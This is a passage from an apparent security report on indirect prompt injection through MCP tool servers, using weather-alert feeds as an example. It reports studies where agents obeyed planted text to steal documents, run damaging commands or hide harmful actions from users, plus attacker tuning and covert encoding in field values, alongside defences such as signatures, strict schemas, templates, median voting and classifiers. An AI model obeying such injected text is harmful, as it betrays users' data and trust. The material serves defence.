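For example, a server that downloads web pages passes the raw contents of a page through a function that limits their length, then returns the resulting text. An alert's `description` follows the same kind of path through the tutorial's weather server.

MCP-BiFlow flagged 549 groups of possible problems in 424 servers, and the reviewers confirmed 118 vulnerable paths in 87 servers. Those 87 are 0.6% of the 15,452 servers, but the share that relay untrusted text could be higher. The reviewers were looking for flaws to report to developers, and the main danger in all 118 paths is something the server itself does. In 111 paths it runs code, in 5 it runs a database query, and in 2 it sends a web request that an attacker can redirect. Hou and colleagues don't say how many of the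 118 involve a tool's reply, and their breakdown has no entry for a reply that simply contains a stranger's text.

Hou and colleagues tested MCP-BiFlow on 32 known vulnerabilities, and it found 30. This set has the same gap, because none of the cases concerns a tool's reply alone. Of the 32, 24 concern only what a client sends to the server. The other 8 are mixed chains, in which text from a tool's reply later contributes to a harmful call, as in the Kubernetes log case. Hou and colleagues explain that public advisories usually centre on a concrete harmful operation. The code of a non-malicious weather server contains no such operation, so a catalogue of software vulnerabilities would probably never list it.

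One confirmed case shows that a feed can be dangerous even if no model follows instructions in it. The server search-solodit-mcp looks up public reports of security flaws on the site Solodit. Its functions are those of a low-privilege tool server, but it unpacks the downloaded data with `eval`, which runs text as program code. Anyone who could alter the site's reply could therefore run code on the machine where the server is installed. A security review would catch this mistake, but it would not catch a hostile flood warning sent through a feed.

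### How much hostile text is in circulation

Several large searches for hostile text came out in April 2026, and all covered web pages, not data feeds. The most detailed, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026), searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of injected instructions. Tutorials and news articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases, so the researchers reviewed all the matches, individually or in groups of similar ones.

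Researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages out of 1.2 billion web addresses in a web archive, or about eight pages in a million. An agent that read 1,000 random pages from this archive every day would come across a page with an injection about once every four months.

Very few of these injections were attempts at theft. The researchers also searched two services that scan the internet for connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387. They sorted these by aim, and one injection could have several:

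| Aim | Injections |
| --- | --- |
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Stop it from reusing personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Make a bot reveal that it is one | 3,096 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, site or person | 1,521 |
| Obtain secrets or the developer's instructions | 13 |

The disruptive group includes 157 attempts to make the agent run a damaging command, such as one that deletes files. The most common wording overall is only a request for random numbers.

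These proportions depend partly on the search phrases. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of the injections openly tell the model to drop its task, but many of their search phrases are instructions to do that. The search would miss a hostile flood warning written without any stock phrase. Thefts aimed at a particular company are more likely than pranks to use careful wording, so 13 may be a severe undercount.

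Google also searched Common Crawl for known phrases, used its Gemini model to judge whether the text was out of place, and had people check the results. It found pranks, attempts to promote businesses in AI answers, and requests that AI systems keep away. Attempts at data theft were few and crude, and Google saw little use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

When Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive, it found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It took this as a sign of growing interest and expects attacks to become more numerous and more sophisticated. That seems plausible, since agents can now do more and are more valuable targets. But Google published no absolute numbers, so the rise could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

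*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani of the security company Forcepoint, describes ten live web pages that the company found by watching for similar phrases. One page contained step-by-step directions for a $5,000 payment, another a command to delete what may have been backups, and a third a request for an API key (a password that programs use). A milder one contained a request for the model to credit the site's author and repeat a nonsense word. Forcepoint, which sells protection against such attacks, doesn't say how many pages it checked, so the ten cases show that this text exists but not how common it is.

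Shared wording across sites is weak evidence that attackers are organised, because people who copy a line from a blog post would produce the same pattern. Sewani treats the wording that several sites share as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments. Khodayari and colleagues found even heavier reuse, with 54 templates covering 95% of their cases. But Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

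None of these results carries over easily to a weather feed. Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in Common Crawl, often to protect their own content, and a weather service has little reason to do that. The closer comparison is with the other 19.4%, which outsiders wrote on someone else's site, in places such as job advertisements or forum comments.

About half of the 15,387 injections were also in HTTP headers, which a web server sends before the page itself. The tutorial's weather server doesn't copy headers into its reply, so an instruction there would never reach the model. Feeds with many outside authors, such as package descriptions, probably resemble the web more than official alerts do.

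A count of pages also says little about the reach of a feed, where a single altered record can reach every subscriber.

### How often an agent obeys

Researchers built AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench in 2024 to test how agents respond to hostile text in their tools' results. Such benchmarks use a fixed set of attacks, which soon becomes outdated as attackers find better wording and developers release new models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues therefore held a public competition, which they describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by trying to hijack agents built on 13 models.

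The competition had 41 scenarios. In each, the agent was partway through an ordinary task and had just received a tool result, file or web page, and the participant wrote a fixed part of that text. In the 18 scenarios with tools, the hostile text went into a plausible free-text field, such as "message" or "review", similar to the `description` of an alert. To succeed, the participant had to make the agent carry out a particular harmful action, and in most scenarios the agent's answer also had to hide this from the user.

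After removing duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attack attempts, of which 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. Attacks succeeded more often against agents with tools (4.82%) than against agents that operate a screen (3.13%) or coding agents (2.51%).

A model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it resisted attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% of the time against Kimi K2. Operators therefore can't assume that a more capable model will ignore a hostile alert.

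Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single attempt, because participants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Someone who alters a weather feed usually has neither advantage. But the competition average underestimates what a well-prepared attacker could do, because it includes beginners' first tries and wording that never worked, whereas that attacker can test many versions privately and put only the best one in a public feed.

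The researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all 13 models. The attack success rate rose from 0.5% to 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and reached 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. At least half of the attacks that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model succeeded again when repeated on the same model.

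A low average attack success rate can also hide scenarios in which a model is vulnerable. Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but at least one participant succeeded against it in 13 of 37 scenarios.

All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates don't describe the models people use in late 2026. Resistance can change a lot between versions. The researchers added Gemini 3 Pro to the reruns, and it obeyed 16% of the selected attacks, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

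### The same text on different models

*Parasites in the Toolchain* comes closer to the situation of a feed, where many agents read identical wording. In the theft test described earlier, the researchers tried the same three hostile texts on several models in up to five host applications, with approval prompts turned off. Adding up the results for each model gives:

| Model | Thefts | Attempts | Attack success rate |
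| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 | 75 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 75 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 75 | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 75 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 | 75 | 71% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 45 | 60 | 75% |

The success rate of these texts varies by model. If they had appeared in a flood warning, a company could have lost documents from most of its agents if they ran on DeepSeek R1, but might have seen no effect if they ran on GPT-5.

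The two zeros don't prove immunity, because even with a true success rate of almost 4%, 75 independent attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. Participants in the competition succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 1.0% of their attempts.

The host can matter as well as the model. The researchers conclude that each model behaved similarly in different hosts, but nine of GPT-4.1's twelve failures happened in one host, Codex. The sample is small, but it suggests that an operator should test the model in the host that will run it.

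### Structured records and plain text

Returning an alert as separate fields rather than one block of text may affect how often models obey instructions injected into it. Khodayari and colleagues ran a related test in which 13 models summarised web pages that contained injections. They supplied the pages in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. With plain text, the rate of obedience reached 8% for smaller models. With formats that kept the page's structure, it was between 0.2% and 1.1%.

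The researchers attribute this to structure preserving cues about the text. For example, a model that sees an instruction inside a hidden comment has reason to doubt that the instruction belongs to the article. Plain text, such as the tutorial server's single block of alerts, removes that cue.

This somewhat supports returning the fields separately, but weather records may not benefit as much. An instruction hidden in a page's code is out of place, but an alert's `description` is where a reader expects prose, and the field's name would make an instruction there look more legitimate. The test also covered only summarization, so it doesn't measure whether structure stops an agent from misusing its tools.

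### What repeated reads add up to

An agent that monitors a feed reads far more than once, so even a low rate can add up. Suppose it reads the same hostile record every hour for ten days, and obeys it 1% of the time. That makes 240 reads. If they are independent, the chance that the agent obeys at least once is:

1 − (1 − 0.01)²⁴⁰ ≈ 0.91, or about 91%

The table shows how the result changes with the rate:

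| Attack success rate per read | Chance of at least one success in a day | Chance in ten days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2% | 21% |
| 0.5% | 11% | 70% |
| 1% | 21% | 91% |

An attack success rate that is reassuring for one read is therefore much less reassuring for an agent that makes repeated reads unattended. However, the calculation assumes that each read is independent, with the same odds. In practice, the same model reads the same words in nearly the same context, so if it ignored them once, it will probably ignore them again.

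Suppose, for example, that 2% of hostile texts work on a certain model half the time and the other 98% never work. The average success rate is again 1%. But if an attacker publishes one of these texts at random, the chance of at least one success in 240 reads is about 2%, compared with 91% if each read independently had a 1% chance. When texts differ like this, the independent calculation gives the highest possible chance for a 1% average.

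An attacker who tests texts first can publish one that often works. If a text works half the time, ten reads give a 99.9% chance of at least one success, so the attack would probably succeed on the first day. The 50% rate is consistent with reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, in which at least half of the successful attacks on Claude and GPT models worked again on the same model.

Another experiment in *Parasites in the Toolchain* shows that an attack's success depends partly on the tools involved and partly on chance. The researchers ran ten chains of three tools ten times each, and 36 of the 100 runs ended in a theft. If every chain had had the same 36% chance, about eight of the ten should have succeeded between two and five times, but only five did. One chain never succeeded and another succeeded eight times, so the odds depended on the combination of tools. But nine of the ten chains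 succeeded at least once and none succeeded every time, so repeating an identical attack did give it new chances.

The hostile record also has to stay in the feed, and ten days is a long time for a weather warning. The sample thunderstorm warning in the CAP standard expires after about an hour, and a forecaster or another reader might notice strange text sooner. A package description can stay unchanged for months, so agents can read it many more times.

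Changes during those ten days can raise or lower the odds. The operator might switch to a more resistant model. The attacker might rewrite the record every hour, which would make the reads much more like independent attempts. If the aim was to steal documents by email, the attacker would learn which wording had worked from the first message to arrive.

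## What can the tool server check before it returns the data?

The tool server handles every record before the host does, so its developer has the first chance to keep hostile text or false numbers away from the model. The developer can check where a record came from, whether it has the expected format, and whether its values are plausible.

| Check | What it stops | What it lets through |
| --- | --- | --- |
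| Origin | records from the wrong machine, or changed on the way | anything a legitimate issuer or contributor wrote |
| Form | text where a number or fixed value belongs, and any free text the server drops | false values in the correct format |
| Plausibility | values that conflict with physics, earlier readings or other sources | small lies, and lies that most of the sources repeat |

### Origin: fixed addresses and encrypted connections

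The simplest origin check is a short list of addresses the server may contact. The tutorial's weather server needs one because it takes the address for its second forecast request from the reply to its first. Someone who altered that reply could redirect the second request to their own machine, or to a machine inside the user's network that outsiders can't reach.

A careless check against the list is easy to get around, according to *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026), a draft for the body that develops internet standards. A domain name can point to a harmless machine when the server checks it and to an internal one when the server connects a moment later. An allowed address can also redirect the server elsewhere. Syed therefore wants servers to check the IP address when they connect and to refuse redirects by default.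 He also wants the operating system to restrict the server's outgoing connections, to limit the harm from a mistake in the server's code. He wrote this for tools that accept a web address as input, but an address that arrives in a feed is just as risky.

An encrypted connection shows that the machine at the other end holds the certificate for the right domain and that nobody changed the reply in transit, but not what happened to the data earlier. A March 2009 message on an OASIS mailing list pointed out that once servers forward public alerts to one another, a break-in at any one of them can compromise every alert downstream. The alternative it described was for issuers to sign alerts at their origin, so that recipients could check them without trusting the machines in between.

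The hostile flood warning in Sacramento would pass both checks, because the attacker wrote it on the reseller's own systems.

### How signed alerts work

To sign an alert, the issuer's software computes a hash of the contents and combines it with a private key that only the issuer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the private key signed these exact contents. Changing one letter of the description makes the signature invalid. The public key comes in a certificate, in which a recognised authority states who owns the key.

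American broadcasters already use equipment that checks signatures automatically. They receive CAP alerts from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates how they handle them. FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Supplies Guidance Regarding the Emergency Alert* (2019) describes what a station's device does:

1. It confirms that the signature matches the alert's contents.
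2. It confirms that the signature came from the certificate included in the alert.
3. It checks that certificate against a chain of certificates stored in the device, including a root certificate that it trusts.
4. It rejects the alert if it can't validate one of the certificates or if one has expired.

The US federal regulation *Obligation to process CAP-formatted EAS messages* (eCFR) requires stations to reject every CAP alert that includes an invalid signature. This is compatible with the OASIS rule against rejecting an alert just because the software can't verify it, since a station's device can run the check and find that the signature is wrong. However, the regulation's wording doesn't cover missing signatures. An attacker who can rewrite an alert can also delete its signature, so a tool server should treat a missing signature as a failure if the source normally signs its alerts.

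Strict checking can also block genuine alerts. One of the certificates in every station's device was due to expire on 8 November 2019, and the replacement came out only on 28 October. Stations that hadn't installed it before the old one expired would have been unable to relay any CAP alert from the federal system, although phone alerts and over-the-air national alerts were unaffected. The FCC gave stations up to 60 more days to install the replacement.

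If an expired certificate caused a tool server to discard every alert and return an empty list, the agent would probably tell the user that no warnings were in force. The server should instead return a fixed error message saying that it couldn't verify the alerts.

### What a valid signature doesn't prove

A correctly signed record can still be false or hostile. If an attacker writes a warning from a forecaster's account, the office's software will sign it like any other warning. As with a volunteer's false temperature, the data is already bad before anyone signs it.

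In a related scenario that OASIS considered when it designed CAP, an inaccurate warning goes out over the real alerting network by mistake. Any signature on that warning would be valid. Officials cancel the warning by sending a second message, so a tool server that stores alerts also has to process cancellations.

The server should also compare an alert's `expires` field with the current time, because an old warning served from a cache can still have a valid signature. The field is optional in the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP). If it is missing, each recipient decides when the alert stops applying, so the developer has to choose a limit, such as a few hours for a thunderstorm.

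Resellers make signatures less useful. If a reseller passes on the Weather Service's signed message unchanged, the tool server can detect tampering by the reseller or by anyone who has broken into the reseller's systems. But if the reseller translates or summarises the alert, the original signature no longer matches and the reseller can only add its own. A signature helps even less with a package description, because the attacker may be the legitimate publisher.

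### Form: which types of data are safe to pass

Model Context Protocol (2025) states in its list of security requirements that servers must "sanitize tool outputs". The item gives no further detail, so developers have to work out what it means for their own data.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives tool servers one useful mechanism, an optional output schema that declares the form of a tool's results. But results that fit a schema can still contain free text. An MCP proposal would let a tool return any JSON value that fits its schema, including a single string. Even under a schema with named fields, a `description` declared as a string could contain a hostile flood warning.

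A schema can keep instructions out only if it admits nothing but narrow types. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, allow whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the developer has vetted. In their design, a quarantined model reads the untrusted material and can pass only values of these types to the separate model that chooses the agent's actions.

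Jacob and colleagues test a shopping agent that reads customer reviews, among other cases. The quarantined model turns each review into two whole numbers, a score from 0 to 10 for how strongly it supports the product and another for its relevance. In this case and two others, a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent, the attack success rate fell to zero. That follows almost directly from the design, since a number can't contain a written instruction. The more informative finding is that the agents could still do useful work. A dishonest review could still get a 10 for support, and the study excludes misleading inputs of this kind.

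*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) also has a model extract only the data the agent needs. It argues that tools often return more data than necessary, that injections are often in the extra data, and that injections typically fail strict format requirements. Extraction by a model could help with web pages, where a program can't find the relevant facts by field name. It seems unnecessary for a weather alert, because the feed already separates the fields. Ordinary code can check whether `severity` is one of five allowed words, and injected text can't change how that check works.

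### A thunderstorm warning before and after

The sample thunderstorm warning in the CAP standard shows what such code would do. Suppose an attacker has added several lines to its description, addressed to an AI assistant and unrelated to the storm. The tutorial's Python version would return five fields as text, with the attacker's lines in the middle. A stricter server would handle the record like this:

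| Field | In the altered alert | What the server does | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `eventCode` | SVR | looks the code up in its own list | severe thunderstorm warning |
| `geocode` | three county codes | looks each one up in its own list | Alpine, Calaveras and Tuolumne |
| `expires` | 17 June 2003, 16:00 | parses it as a date and checks the range | the same time |
| `severity` | Severe | compares it with five permitted values | severe |
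| `urgency` | Immediate | compares it with five permitted values | immediate |
| `certainty` | Observed | compares it with five permitted values | observed |
| `responseType` | Shelter | compares it with nine permitted values | take shelter |
| `event`, `headline`, `areaDesc` | short free text | drops them | nothing |
| `description` | the storm's position and hazards, then the attacker's lines | drops it | nothing |
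| `instruction` | advice to take cover | drops it | nothing |

The server then fills in a template and returns this text:

> Severe thunderstorm warning for Alpine, Calaveras and Tuolumne counties, California, until 16:00 on 17 June 2003. Severity: severe. Urgency: immediate. Certainty: observed. Recommended response: take shelter. The full warning is on the National Weather Service website.

A template protects against prompt injection when the server's developer wrote all of the wording and the feed only determines which words and numbers to use. It loses this protection if the server pastes outside strings into it. *How we defend MCP tool outputs from prompt injection*, by Arcjet, which sells security software, gives the example of a sentence reporting that a website has blocked a request. If the sentence includes the request's address and header text, the attacker has written part of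 it. Arcjet adds that encoding the values differently doesn't solve the problem, since a model may still understand them.

The developer also has to limit how many values each field can have. CAP allows any number of `responseType` entries in one alert, so a server that checks only each entry could pass on a list of thousands. Jacob and colleagues limit list length because an attacker could encode a message in a long series of permitted values.

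Some services need to keep a short name from the feed, such as the name of a weather station. OASIS allows nearly every Unicode character in CAP text, including invisible ones and letters that look identical to others. The server should first normalise the name (convert equivalent characters to one standard form) and remove invisible characters. It should then check the length, because normalising can turn one character into several. Even 40 ordinary letters leave room for a short command, so it is safer to replace the name with one from the developer's list.

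### How much the attacker can still choose

An attacker who controls the whole feed can still choose among the permitted values. The four fixed-list fields in the template allow this much choice:

| Field | Permitted values | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `responseType` | 9 | 3.2 |
| `urgency` | 5 | 2.3 |
| `severity` | 5 | 2.3 |
| `certainty` | 5 | 2.3 |
| **All four together** | **1,125** | **10.1** |

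The event code adds another 5.6 bits if the server's list has 50 types of event. An end time rounded to a quarter of an hour within the next day has 96 possible values, which adds 6.6 bits. The county list can carry the most, up to 58 bits, because California has 58 counties and an alert could name any combination of them. The developer can reduce this to one bit by having the tool report only whether the alert covers the user's own county. The total for all the fields is then about 23 bits.

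A 2,000-character description could carry more than 13,000 bits, and the attacker could write it in plain English, which the model reads directly. A message hidden in a list of counties would work only if something else had told the model how to decode it.

Just one of these choices is enough, though, to change `responseType` from Shelter to AllClear, which would signal to people in the path of a storm that the danger had passed.

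### Why filtering out commands doesn't work

A filter that removes only the commands and keeps the rest of the free text would have to distinguish commands meant for an AI assistant from those meant for the public, because most genuine alerts contain commands too. An attacker can avoid obvious wording, for example by describing the desired action as a normal part of the emergency procedure.

Hostile alerts are also likely to be very rare, so even a good filter would mostly remove text from genuine ones. If 10 alerts in a million are hostile, a filter that catches nine of them but wrongly removes text from 1% of genuine alerts would alter about 10,000 genuine alerts.

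Dropping all free text avoids this guesswork, but how much the user loses depends on the alert. With the thunderstorm warning, the user loses the storm's position, its speed and the mention of hail, but still learns what to do, where and until when. With an evacuation order, the user loses more, because the `instruction` field would normally contain the route or the shelter.

The CAP standard also includes a sample AMBER alert, a public appeal about an abducted child. Its descriptions of the child, the suspect and the car are all free text. Without them, readers would learn only that someone had abducted a child in Los Angeles County, which is too little for anyone to help find the child.

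One advantage of a template over the original text is that the developer can have a competent person translate the template once. The Spanish version that comes with the sample AMBER alert mistranslates the child's red shorts as "red short circuits".

### Plausibility: ranges, changes and neighbours

The server can catch a false value only by comparing it with something else. For hostile API responses, the Coalition for Secure AI's table of threats and controls lists sanitisation, guardrails, isolation and cryptographic integrity, but no check on whether a value such as a temperature is correct.

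Weather services have much more experience with bad readings, because instruments break far more often than anyone tampers with them. NOAA's software checks the readings from outside networks in stages:

- **Range:** it compares each value with physical limits.
- **Consistency within the station:** it compares related values. The dew point, for example, can't be higher than the air temperature.
- **Rate of change:** it compares each value with the station's previous ones.
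- **Neighbours:** it estimates what the station should report from the stations around it and compares the two.

If a station's reading is inconsistent with its neighbours' readings, the software can re-estimate it, leaving out one neighbour at a time in case one of them is wrong. NOAA normally flags a suspect reading rather than deleting it, since a sudden change may be real. A tool server that copies the reading without the flag discards the results of these checks.

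A range check would have passed the second Paris spike, a rise of 5 °C in 12 minutes, because the peak was a possible temperature for Paris in April. A check for consistency among the station's own values might also have passed it, because relative humidity fell as the air warmed, as it normally does. A limit of 3 °C per 12 minutes would have caught the jump, and so would a comparison with neighbouring stations.

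A more patient attacker could have raised the reading by half a degree every 12 minutes. After two hours it would have been 5 °C too high without breaking the limit. The comparison with neighbours would still have caught the error, unless the attacker had changed the neighbours' readings too.

The server can also check alerts for contradictions. If a record combines AllClear with an urgency of Immediate, the server should return an error instead of choosing one of the values. It should do the same if the end time is before the start time. These checks stop careless forgeries, but an attacker who has read the standard can easily write a false alert without contradictions.

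### The median of five feeds

The fruit grower's false forecast of 4 °C would pass most of these checks. It is a normal temperature for the season, and forecasts often change by a few degrees between updates. The grower needs other feeds to compare it with, because the attacker could also change the forecasts for nearby towns if they came from the same feed.

Suppose the server collects five forecasts of tonight's low and takes the median, which is the middle value once they are in order:

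| | Forecasts in order (°C) | Mean | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All honest | −2.4, −2.1, −2.0, −1.8, −1.6 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Two false | −2.4, −2.1, −1.8, 4.0, 4.0 | 0.3 | −1.8 |
| Three false | −2.4, −2.1, 4.0, 4.0, 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

With two false forecasts, the mean rises above freezing and the heaters stay off. The median is −1.8 °C, and it would be the same if both false forecasts were 40 °C. At least three of the five values are always at or below the median, and at least three are at or above it. Only two values are false, so each group includes at least one genuine value, and the median always lies between the lowest and highest genuine values. In general, a median of 2*k* + 1 readings withstands *k* false ones.

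This guarantee is weaker on a night close to freezing. Suppose the three honest forecasts are −0.6, −0.2 and 0.3 °C, and the two false ones are 4 °C. The median is then 0.3 °C, which is within the honest range, but the attacker has still kept the heaters off. The grower could instead run the heaters whenever the median is below 1 °C. This would sometimes waste fuel, but would probably cost less than losing the crop.

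### Why five feeds may count as one

The median protects the grower only if an attacker would have to corrupt the feeds separately. Many weather apps and commercial services take their data from the same few national forecasts. If three of the grower's five feeds come from one reseller, an attacker who breaks into that reseller can falsify three values and control the median.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose each upstream source has a 1% chance of being under an attacker's control on a given night. If all five feeds are independent, the chance that at least three are false is:

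10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001, or about 1 in 100,000

If three of the five feeds share a source, the median fails whenever that source does, which is 1 night in 100. The grower would then be paying for five feeds but would be no better protected than with one. Counting the three as a single feed would be better, because the median of the resulting three feeds withstands one false value.

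Agreement between channels can mislead people in the same way. In another CAP scenario, a single message sets off every warning system in a community, so citizens, OASIS says, "get corroboration of the alert through multiple channels". This rules out a fault in one siren, but all the channels would also repeat a false message. The CAP scenario for tsunami sirens has better evidence because each siren combines its own sensor's readings with those of other sensors along the beach.

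For the grower, a thermometer in the orchard would be a more independent check than another weather app. It measures the current temperature rather than forecasting the low, so the server couldn't simply add its reading to the five forecasts. But if the orchard is already at 0.5 °C at ten in the evening and still cooling, a forecast low of 4 °C must be wrong.

Usually only one office issues public alerts for a place, so the server may have no second alert to compare. It can still check the alert against radar or river gauges, but an agent shouldn't discard an official flood warning just because the nearest gauge looks normal.

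### Who has to do this work

The issuer has to sign the records, and a reseller has to keep the signatures intact. The developer of the tool server, who knows which fields the feed contains and what they mean, has to do nearly everything else. An operator who uses someone else's server can run the same checks in a small program between the server and the host, but only if the server returns the fields separately. If the server combines them into one block of text, the program can't reliably tell where a field ends, because an attacker's text could imitate the next field's label.

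Many servers do none of this, partly because developers copy examples. The Model Context Protocol tutorial relays free text, which is hard to reconcile with the specification's requirement to sanitise outputs. Temporal, whose software helps programs recover from crashes, reuses the alert function from the tutorial's Python version in its documentation, with the `description` and `instruction` fields unchanged. Developers who start from either example get a working weather server, but neither gives them a reason to re-examine those two fields.

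MCP also divides responsibility by telling servers to sanitise their outputs and clients to validate the results, so each side can assume that the other has done the checking. The NSA warns that the protocol leaves schema enforcement to developers. *The Security Risks of MCP Servers*, from the testing and certification company Bureau Veritas, advises developers to return only data that the system itself generated, unless they need more. For servers that do need more, as a weather server always does, it suggests strict schemas or tags around the data.

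Developers also have good reasons to pass text through. A developer who publishes a general-purpose server doesn't know whether the user wants a one-line warning or the storm's exact path. A strict schema can reject genuine records when the Weather Service adds a new event code. A developer whose server removes the advice from a tornado warning may also feel more responsible for the result than one whose server relays a malicious warning. And the developer has to do the work of adding checks, while the benefit goes to users who have connected their email and files.

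We would start with a fixed address list, a strict parser, a template and range checks. The first three take a modest amount of code for one feed and remove the attacker's free text completely, and range checks add a few more lines. Several independent feeds cost money and need upkeep, so they make sense mainly where an agent acts on a number without asking anyone, as in the orchard. None of these measures helps with the AMBER alert, which is useful only if its free text passes through the server. The host then has to limit what that text can do.

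## What can the agent's host do with text it has to pass on?

Some questions need an answer in prose. A user who asks why a storm will probably miss Sacramento wants the forecaster's discussion, the text in which a weather office explains its forecast. A server can't put that explanation into a template, because its developer doesn't know in advance what the forecaster will write. The server has to pass the whole text to the host, including anything an attacker has added. The host then controls what the model reads and which tool calls run.

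The host can handle such text in five ways, listed here from the weakest guarantee to the strongest:

1. mark the text as data before the model reads it
2. run a classifier that looks for injected instructions
3. have a second model rewrite the text without those instructions
4. have a separate model with no tools extract only what the agent needs
5. label the text and refuse consequential actions that depend on it

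Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared several of these on the AgentDojo benchmark, whose tasks use email, banking, travel and team-chat tools. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Treatment | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 83.0% | 57.7% |
| Marking | 71.7% | 41.7% |
| Classifier | 41.5% | 8.0% |
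| Rewriting | 74.1% | 0.0% |
| CaMeL (extraction and labels combined) | 53.6% | 0.0% |

The researchers couldn't fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so its row in the table uses its developers' published figures. The table covers only fixed attacks, whose wording doesn't change in response to the defence. Against these, rewriting looks best, since it stops every attack and reduces useful work by only nine points.

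### Marking the text as data

*Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024) describes two simple ways to mark outside text. In delimiting, the host puts one symbol before the text and another after it, and the developer instructs the model never to obey anything between them. In datamarking, the host also repeats a special symbol throughout the text, so that even a sentence in the middle of a long alert is marked.

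Marking takes little compute because it needs no second model. However, the model still reads every word and may not follow the rule about the symbols. In the AgentDojo comparison, about seven in ten of the attacks that succeeded without marking still succeeded with it. Spotlighting is now mainly of historical interest, since hosts already mark tool results and developers train their models to resist commands in them.

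### Detecting injections with a classifier

A classifier is a small model that scores how likely a text is to contain an injection. *RAISED* (2026) describes an agent connected to Prompt Guard 2, a classifier from Meta. The host runs every new tool result through the classifier. If the safety score is below 0.5, the host replaces the entire result with a notice that it has left out data because of a prompt injection. Otherwise it passes the result on unchanged.

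Replacing the entire result with a notice is risky for weather alerts. The tutorial server returns all of a state's alerts as one block of text, so flagging one would remove them all. An attacker could suppress a genuine flood warning by adding something to it that the classifier is sure to flag. The notice at least keeps the agent from reporting that no warnings are in force. If the server returned each alert separately, the host could withhold only the suspicious one.

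Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen classifiers on the kind of text an agent's tools return. To get tool results that were certainly harmless, Liu ran the correct tool calls, without a language model, for each task in AgentDojo and in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Liu then planted injections and ran the same calls again. A third benchmark, BIPIA, supplied emails, tables and code.

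The table shows four of the fifteen. The first column uses each classifier's default threshold. For the others, Liu adjusted the threshold until the classifier flagged 1% of harmless texts:

| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | Injections caught, AgentDojo | Injections caught, τ-bench | Injections caught, BIPIA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
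| PIGuard | 29.5% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

PIGuard gave the maximum score to a message that only confirmed a changed password. At its default threshold, it would have interrupted 60% of AgentDojo's tasks even with no attacker present. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data, which explains its excellent result on that benchmark. Horizon-Labs did best on both agent benchmarks, and its developers had trained it on text that resembles tool results.

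An operator therefore can't choose a classifier by its published score alone and should test it on records from the feed in question. This is especially important for weather alerts, because none of Liu's test sets consists of them and genuine alerts contain so many commands that the false alarm rate could be much higher. Even at a rate of 1%, an agent that reads hourly updates would lose a harmless one about every four days.

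### Rewriting the text

Bhagwatkar and colleagues, most of whom work at the software company ServiceNow, built the rewriting filter in the first table. The host gives a second model the user's request and the tool's result, and that model rewrites the result without anything that looks like an injected instruction. The agent reads only the rewritten version.

Rewriting suits a forecaster's discussion better than a classifier does, because the user still gets the rest of the text. The rewriting model also has the user's question, so it can keep the advice to move to higher ground and remove a request for account numbers, whereas a filter that deletes every command would remove both.

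The filter moderately reduced the agent's useful work. Bhagwatkar and colleagues examined nine tasks on which the agent did worse with the filter in at least two of three runs, and attributed seven of these failures to the agent's mistakes and two to text that the filter had removed. The filter produced 2.7 times as many output tokens as an agent with no defence, because a model has to write out every result again. A model that rewrites a forecast could also change a number by accident, so a careful host would check that every figure in the new version appears in the original.

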